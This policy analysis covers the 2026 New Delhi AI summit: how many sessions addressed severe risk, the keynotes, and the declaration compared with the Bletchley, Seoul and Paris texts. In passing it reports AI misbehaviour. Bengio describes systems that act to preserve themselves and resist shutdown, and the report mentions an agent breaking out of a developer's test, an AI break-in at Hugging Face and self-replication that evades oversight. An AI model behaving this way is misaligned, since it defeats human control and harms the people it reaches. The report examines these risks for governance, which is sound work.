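The summit had over 3,250 speakers, according to The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026). Sources disagree about the number of sessions, and Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* put the number of official sessions at 400. The most detailed breakdown is in NanoBits' *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026), a newsletter whose author used AI tools to sort 529 livestreamed sessions into 14 categories. Society and social good was the largest category, with 124 sessions, while AI governance and policy had 92 and education and skills had 57.

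NanoBits did not count sessions on severe risks separately. The table below covers sessions that agendas, registration pages and reports describe clearly enough to classify. It applies a loose standard for frontier safety, including keynotes in which the speaker spent only a few sentences on severe risks.

| Subject | Number found | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk as the main subject | 3 | AISC's ministers' panel; a roundtable on catastrophic and dual-use risks; the Ada Lovelace Institute's panel on enforcing red lines |
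| Severe risk as one theme among several | 6 | The research symposium; the UN session on science in AI governance; a roundtable on AI agents; a session on a risk database for India; Sam Altman's keynote; Dario Amodei's keynote |
| Trust, fairness, accountability or child safety | 11 | Three sessions on children; others on education, technical standards, public audit, shared accountability, trust in innovation, shared prosperity, and data and exclusion; the launch of a Global South research network |

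The nine sessions in the first two rows are 1.7% of the 529 livestreams, but the list is certainly incomplete. If two out of three such sessions are missing from these sources, the true number would be 27, or about 5%. The maximum is about 23%, if every governance session and all 29 sessions in NanoBits' category for events and keynotes dealt with severe risks. Not all of them did, since the governance category included sessions on certification and public audit. A reasonable estimate is therefore between 1% and 5%.

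The ratio of nine to eleven is less informative, and the real gap was probably much wider. People who work on frontier safety publicise their sessions to one another, so those sessions are easier to find than, say, a panel on fairness in hospital software.

NanoBits found that AI tools for designing biological material got little attention in the governance sessions, although more than 1,500 such tools exist. Child safety got more attention, and one session on it had 3,600 views. The government's outline agenda, published by IndiaAI, lists no session on frontier safety.

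Goa's Directorate of Higher Education published summaries of 13 sessions. Three were about safe or responsible AI, one each on schools, technical standards and African languages, and none was about severe risks. But an education department was likely to choose sessions on education, and even in a random sample of 13, finding none on severe risks could not rule out that about 20% of all sessions covered them.

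Ravindran gave a very different figure, telling Singh that more than 60% of the summit's events were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The published notes to the interview change this to "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", leaving out access, which was the summit's main theme. With access included, a session on cheap computing for start-ups counts towards the 60%, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many events were about safety.

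The roundtable on catastrophic risks was the official session closest to AISC's concerns. Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists AI Safety South Africa, ILINA and the Tech Governance Project as its facilitators. They chose catastrophic and dual-use risks (those from tools with both peaceful and harmful uses) because regional policy discussions had neglected these risks. African organisations put the subject on the programme, which suggests that concern about it is not limited to rich countries.

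Most sessions with "safe" in the title focused on concerns other than frontier risk. According to its registration page, People+ai's *Safe AI* (2026), for example, was about who decides when AI is safe enough to use across a whole population. The proposed answer included shared tests and clear accountability, which would let a hospital or farm agency judge a product without becoming an expert in safety. A frontier developer could use the same methods, but the session was designed for people who deploy AI.

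The risk database, ASTRA, was somewhere in between. Its makers argued that international lists of AI risks overlook India's circumstances, such as caste bias and poor internet connections. Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* lists a speaker on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

### The research symposium

The most prominent official discussion of loss of control was at the research symposium on Wednesday 18 February, the same day as AISC's conference. Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked the speakers for concrete ideas on making AI safe, according to DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026), though he emphasised practical uses in health care, farming and climate.

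Yoshua Bengio warned that AI abilities were outpacing tests and safeguards. He listed problems ranging from flattery and bias to cyber misuse and systems that act to preserve themselves. He argued that many of these are side effects of how developers train AI. A system that learns to imitate people may pick up their dislike of being switched off, and a system that learns to pursue a goal may learn that staying on helps it reach that goal. Bengio wanted developers to move to models built on scientific reasoning, which would explain and predict things without having goals of their own.

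Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, thought AI was much further from human abilities. He said language models do not really understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and plan poorly. He wanted "world models", which predict the result of an action before the system takes it. Such a system could discard any plan whose predicted result broke a rule.

LeCun and Bengio disagreed about how soon the danger will come, but both said that today's designs lack adequate safety controls. LeCun's proposed alternative is only as safe as its predictions, so it might break a rule because it failed to predict a consequence. Bengio's might be safe until a customer connects it to tools and gives it a task.

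According to NanoBits, the symposium's keynote session with Hassabis, Bengio and LeCun had 19,000 views, about 20 times the average for a governance session. The week's most popular livestream, on AI and the future of skills, had 45,000.

### The UN session on scientific evidence

On Friday morning, António Guterres opened a UN session on the role of science in international AI governance. The programme from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists Brad Smith of Microsoft as the keynote speaker and Bengio as one of the people opening the discussion. Ravindran was on the panel, and Josephine Teo of Singapore closed the session a few hours before she joined AISC's panel. The subjects included testing, benchmarks and getting evidence to policymakers.

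That day Guterres announced that the UN had formed a new expert panel on AI whose aims include human control of the technology, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Ravindran also became a member. The panel can tell governments what the evidence shows, but it cannot regulate companies. It could still help with the "evidence dilemma" that Stephen Clare described at Tuesday's briefing, particularly for governments without their own testers.

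### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

On Friday afternoon, research groups from India, Africa and Latin America launched a network to study AI safety in developing countries. Earlier announcements had included "AI Safety" in the network's name, but it launched as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. IDRC (2026), a Canadian development funder, listed the Indian government as a co-host of the launch. Ravindran said the network was an unofficial result of the summit and had the IndiaAI Mission's blessing.

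Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries will not have their own safety institutes soon, so researchers and civil society groups need to supply the missing evidence. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI in more languages
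- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the phrase a pregnant woman uses to say her waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot might take this for a remark about housework and fail to send her to a hospital. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, warned that a farming assistant with a male voice could increase violence against women in some households.

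These failures could kill people, and testers in California would probably miss them. But they are very different from misuse or loss of control, which none of the five projects addressed. Abhishek Singh's speech at the launch also moved away from those risks. He said the *International AI Safety Report* had identified the risks of frontier AI and people now needed tools to address them, but his main example of a missing tool was a test of how well models perform in India's 22 official languages.

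The project on government purchasing may prove the most useful for frontier safety. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said companies face "no penalty of not being safe". Governments could create such a penalty through their purchasing terms.

Ambassador Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes. He also said the "global north" of AI was really two countries and a few companies.

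If Digital Watch's times are right, the launch and AISC's ministers' panel both began at 17:00. Research ICT Africa listed the roundtable on catastrophic risks for 17:30, so people interested in both kinds of safety would have had trouble attending all three events.

### Altman, Amodei and Kratsios

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Sam Altman said on Thursday that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. If so, he said, by the end of 2028 data centres could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He called this an extraordinary statement and accepted that it could be wrong.

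He said that regulation was urgent and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate AI between countries and respond quickly to changing circumstances. He did not say whether it would have inspectors like the IAEA's, or what they would inspect.

Altman's main fear was that one company or country would control the technology. He wanted to spread power widely and accept that some things would go wrong, so that nothing would go "mega wrong". This argument is reasonable for dictatorship but weaker for biology, because a single failure involving a contagious enough pathogen could be catastrophic. Altman predicted that capable biological models would be openly available and could help people create new pathogens. He proposed a defence involving the whole of society but gave no details.

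He also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing gradually more capable systems so that society can adapt to each, saying it had worked "surprisingly well so far". Gradual release does not help with dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei spoke the same morning. He predicted that AI would soon surpass most people at most cognitive tasks, and that large groups of AI agents would be able to coordinate at superhuman speed. He named three risks: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, but saw an even stronger opportunity in studying the economy together, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026).

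Amodei spent about 95 of his roughly 770 words on these risks and the testing offer. Much of the rest was about Anthropic's new office in Bengaluru, its Indian partners and the benefits of AI. Few people heard either warning in person. Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because security staff had restricted entry at short notice.

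The next day Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected the kind of institution Altman had in mind. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would prevent AI from leading to a brighter future, according to Space Daily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presents this as continuing Vice President Vance's effort in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity.

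Kratsios and Altman both objected to concentrated power, but they worried about different people holding it. Kratsios's objection is stronger against rules for ordinary uses of AI than against a body that tests only a handful of frontier models. A farmer in Bihar, for example, should not have to wait for an office in Geneva to approve an irrigation app. The United States also has its own reason to object to such a body, since most of the companies inspected would be American.

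Kratsios offered other countries American technology instead. He said no country could realistically build everything itself, but that American companies could build AI infrastructure that the buyer would own. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) described this as a "sovereign" model built on American technology.

Speakers in the summit's governance sessions had a stricter idea of sovereignty. According to NanoBits, they wanted to ensure that no foreigner had a "kill switch" for their country's AI. Owning the data centre would not be enough if the model still came from abroad, because a foreign government could freeze it, as Washington froze Anthropic's in June. This aim is in tension with a frontier safety request made at AISC's briefing, where people asked for stop controls that reach every part of a system. A control that lets a developer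 stop a dangerous model everywhere also lets the developer's government switch off a foreign customer.

China was almost absent from Delhi and had no comparable voice there. Of the two countries that would matter most to an AI version of the IAEA, one had rejected the idea and the other had largely stayed away, although both later endorsed the summit's declaration, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

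### Two readings of the summit

One reading is that the organisers pushed safety aside. Transformer argued that the first two summits achieved concrete commitments because they were small and focused, and that Paris and Delhi diluted that focus. Nicolas Miailhe of AISC, who had a similar worry, said a good consultant would tell an organiser with seven themes to push one or two. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School wanted a small group of leading AI countries and companies for advanced AI, and a separate, larger forum for public benefits. She doubted that an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that builds no frontier models.

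In Ravindran's view, India widened the meaning of safety to suit people who need AI for basic services. He argued that trust is broader than safety because people must also be able to see that a system is safe. He also counted job losses as a safety issue, since AI was not ready to do that work alone. Some critics of the summit's vagueness would accept part of this argument. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South.

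Ravindran also said that it would be wrong to open a conversation in a developing country with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". He may not have meant the number literally, but how much priority the risk deserves depends on its probability, and Bengio and LeCun would not agree on that either. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and better health care in India alone could save far more people. At 1%, expected deaths would be 80 million, and the risk would belong near the top of any country's agenda.

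The programme was large enough to cover severe risks alongside the wider agenda. Twenty more sessions on those risks would have taken up less than 4% of it, so the wider agenda does not explain why they got so little time. The shortage of follow-up is harder to defend than how few speeches there were, because several famous people warned about frontier AI in Delhi, but neither the working group nor the new network took on a project about misuse or loss of control.

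### India's debate about a safety institute

India's IT ministry had already published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, drafted by a committee under Ravindran. They rely mostly on existing laws and regulators and do not propose a general AI law. The government had also set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

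The Hugging Face break-in made this look inadequate to many Indian commentators. On 20 September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, called for independent checks on AI systems, rules on who may use which models, and compulsory incident reporting. They thought the guidelines were good but that India lacked experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Their proposals were close to what AISC's speakers had wanted in February. Ravindran, who had chaired the summit's safety group, had been moving towards this position since June, when he called AI's new ability to find and exploit software flaws alarming if India was complacent.

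Others disagreed about who should face binding rules. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured, which would presumably gain from more testing, told Business Standard that India needed a regulator that could investigate incidents and delay the release of a frontier model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, wanted binding rules only for those who use AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services. He would extend them to model developers if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models.

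Mangalwedhe's approach suits a country that mostly uses models developed in other countries. It would make an Indian bank responsible for a faulty loan system, but it would not cover a foreign AI agent that broke into the bank and whose developer was not one of the bank's suppliers.

The government's position changed less. It still saw no reason to slow India's AI work, because it focused on applications for people's needs. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, did warn that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation (Chatterjee, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, 2026). Analysts interviewed by CNA also thought that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

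By 1 October the argument had reached the national papers' opinion pages. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence. On the same day, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) in the Hindustan Times demanded a safety institute, although India officially already had one. It defined safety institutes as bodies that test models for risk and develop ways to measure it, so the complaint was probably about what the existing institute could do. Three days later, after American companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted India to write its own rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks.

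A stronger institute would still need access to the models it was meant to test. Ravindran had said in June that two countries controlled the most capable models, and that India might have to negotiate with governments, using its large market as leverage. Amodei's offer of joint testing in Delhi could be another way to get that access.

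## The summit declaration and its predecessors

India published the New Delhi declaration on AI impact on Saturday 21 February, the day after the ministers' panel. It is the one text from the week that most of the attending governments endorsed, so any official agreement on frontier safety should appear there, but it contains very little.

### The passage on security

The version of the declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a short passage on each of the summit's seven themes. The safety passage is three sentences long, about 100 words. In it, governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and of economic benefits. They note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions,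 and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, and its guidance note.

The phrase "potential security aspects" is vague enough that it commits nobody to a particular meaning. Engineers usually use "security" for protecting a system from attackers, such as a thief trying to copy a model's weights, and "safety" for protecting people from the system. A bank's fraud checker would be secure but not safe if nobody could hack it but it froze the accounts of thousands of honest customers. Governments may also have been thinking of national security, which would cover biological weapons.

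The summit's official theme was "Safe and Trusted AI", but the passage is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm", "frontier", "governance" or "human rights". It uses "voluntary" ten times. One guess is that the drafters preferred "secure" because it suited Washington and London, which had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025.

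Some press coverage made the declaration sound stronger than it is. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens, but none of those three is in the declaration.

Negotiators had settled the wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, has the same security passage word for word, and most later changes elsewhere corrected spelling and grammar. The arguments made in Delhi that week, at the Imperial Hotel or on the main stage, therefore had no visible effect on the text. India's government told reporters that it had delayed the release from Friday to Saturday to gather more signatures, and the extra day seems to have changed only the list of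 endorsers. Anyone who wanted a sentence on loss of control needed to persuade the negotiators by early February at the latest.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The Commons is the most concrete item in the security passage. The declaration describes it as a platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" that anyone can use and adapt. For example, a health ministry that wants to buy a chatbot could download a test of how often chatbots give wrong doses, translate it, and add questions about local diseases.

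The idea was earlier called an "AI Safety Commons". CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* lists a keynote and a panel on it in the agenda for a pre-summit event that Balaraman Ravindran, the working group's chair, opened. The keynote speaker was Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The name no longer included "Safety" by the time governments endorsed the declaration, and the word was later removed from the name of the Global South research network too.

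Support for the guidance note is also narrower than the declaration suggests, because only 22 countries endorsed the note itself.

The OECD's call for open-source tools, which closed on 31 March 2026, was meant to supply both the OECD's own catalogue and the "forthcoming" Commons. There seems to be no public report that the Commons had opened by early December 2026. The catalogue serves part of the same purpose in the meantime, so the submitted tools may still be useful.

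Even if the Commons opens, an open library is a poor place for some of the most important frontier safety tests. To test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, testers need questions with correct answers, and publishing those answers would help anyone trying to grow one. Sensitive tests are better shared among a few trusted institutes, as ministers in Seoul planned in 2024. The Commons could still hold software for running evaluations, guidance on stop controls for agents, and tests of whether guardrails still work in less widely spoken languages.

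### The texts of the four summits

The earlier declarations show how much the governments' language has changed. The Bletchley text below comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Paris text from the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025). The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three documents produced at Seoul. The table uses the ministers' statement because it is the most detailed and has the most endorsers.

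| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is frontier AI named? | Yes, with a definition | Yes, throughout the safety part | No | No |
| Severe risks named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that "evade human oversight" | None; the nearest is "risks of AI to information integrity" | None; the nearest is "potential security aspects" |
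| What governments undertake | To "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to support a research network | To "identify thresholds" for severe risk with companies and researchers, and to share tests through safety institutes | To start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, and to "continue the work on AI transparency" | To cooperate further; they mostly "take note of" or recognise voluntary projects |
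| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | A list of coming events, including a summit in Kigali | "Continued cooperation", with no date |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | 58 countries and two organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | 86 countries and two organisations at release, including all three; later 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |

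The Seoul ministers were the most specific. They named "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval as a way a system could escape oversight, which is very close to the self-copying rule that supporters of red lines now propose. They also called on governments to promote credible outside evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks. If governments had turned those paragraphs into rules over the next two years, much of what AISC's speakers asked for in Delhi would already have existed.

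The ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. That left the companies to choose their own thresholds under the separate pledges they had made in Seoul.

The declarations had therefore lost most of their content on frontier AI before India took over as host. In Paris, governments still praised the first two summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety and noted the companies' commitments, but the Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit.

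The Seoul statement also covers both development and severe risks in a few pages. Ministers included long parts on innovation and inclusivity, with help for developing countries, and asked for testing methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity". They also addressed biological weapons and deceptive AI. This is evidence against the argument that India had to drop severe risks to make room for development.

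### Breadth and content

At release, 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) and the agency report in Malay Mail. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those that joined afterwards. The foreign ministry's page now lists 90 countries, the EU and IFAD (a UN agency that finances farming projects).

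The signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. These six would probably not all sign a demanding text about AI. Nigeria and South Africa, which were among the countries the summit was for, are missing from the list, although both had signed in Paris.

Declarations with more signatories tend to contain less, because each additional government is another that could reject a clause. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a mild clause on loss of control, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is about 24% with 28 governments and about 1% with 90. In practice, many governments follow an ally, and some signatures matter more than others. A small island state's absence can go unnoticed, while the United States' absence makes headlines, so the drafters had to worry most about a handful of objectors.

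But the number of signatories can't be the whole explanation. The United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley in 2023. Of the 28 countries there, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi declaration just over two years later, even though it doesn't contain the word "risk" and AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

The biggest change over that time was probably in Washington. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement the following month, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Khaleej Times reported that the Americans had warned that regulation could slow innovation. The Delhi declaration omits human rights, market concentration and a UN dialogue on governance, which were all in the Paris text, and calls almost every project it mentions voluntary.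 On the Friday, the United States and India signed a separate declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The United States also endorsed the main declaration, which was already close to its position.

The drafters seem to have removed most things a major government might object to, including mention of severe risk, rather than singling out frontier safety.

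Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025, a British government spokesperson complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address hard questions about national security. The Delhi declaration has less on governance than the Paris statement and does little more than mention security. Perhaps Britain did not want to stay out of a declaration that the United States was joining.

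### Criticism and defence of the text

Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda. That is a fair inference, though a government may also sign a text because the text requires nothing of it. IAPS found the language largely aspirational and borrowed from past UN resolutions.

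Stuart Russell was kinder, as with the company pledges, and called the declaration's commitments "not completely inconsequential".

A stronger defence is that a weak text acceptable to every major power keeps them talking. If American and Chinese officials keep attending the same summits and endorsing the same documents, they will already have a forum to use after a serious incident, when setting up a new one would take months. A text that named loss of control might have driven one of the two countries away.

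Events since Paris give this defence only limited support. The United States refused to sign in 2025 but sent a delegation to Delhi a year later, so refusing to sign does not seem to stop a government from taking part in later summits. The American and Chinese governments set up their own arrangement for AI incidents after a bilateral summit in September 2026, and the UN's dialogue in July grew out of a General Assembly process. Neither depended on the Delhi declaration, which does not promise another meeting.

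A weak text can also make later texts harder to strengthen, because diplomats like to start from language that everyone has already accepted. If a delegation at the next summit proposes a paragraph on biological weapons, another can reply that 90 countries accepted a text without one in Delhi. The first delegation could point to Bletchley and Seoul, but those texts are older and have far fewer signatures.

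A voluntary agreement can still be effective. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, has no power to make law. But its standards include precise figures, such as core capital of at least 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so national regulators can copy them into binding rules and outsiders can see who has not. The Delhi security passage contains no figure, test or duty that a government could copy into law, which seems a more serious weakness than the word "voluntary".

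### Plans for the Geneva summit

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on the Thursday that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

Switzerland has brought the word "safe" back but has said little about severe risks. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two equal priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". If organisers take "use" literally, the second priority would cover a hospital's chatbot but not an agent that breaks out of a developer's test, as OpenAI's did in July. The office adds that the plan should stay open enough to take account of new developments, which leaves room for a broader reading.

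The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, had raised other concerns on 6 July, when he addressed the UN dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries that campaign for freedom online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. The speech is weak evidence of what Switzerland wants now, because he was speaking for a coalition with its own priorities, and five days before the attack on Hugging Face.

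In August the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the direction of the 2027 Geneva summit and help produce results. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. This matters for frontier safety because AI companies are obvious candidates for sponsorship.

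Some Swiss politicians want a much firmer agenda. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, used his column *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November to call for an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy, important banks, and chemical and biological hazards. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models, and thinks Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for banks. He says that members of all parliamentary groups have backed a motion calling for this kind of ambition and the money to support it, and that the government, hesitant at first, now recommends accepting it. The government has not announced that extreme risks will be on the summit's agenda.

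Before the summit, Switzerland plans a series of meetings called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. If negotiators again finish the declaration before delegations arrive, these meetings will be a better chance to get severe risks into the text than any event during summit week.
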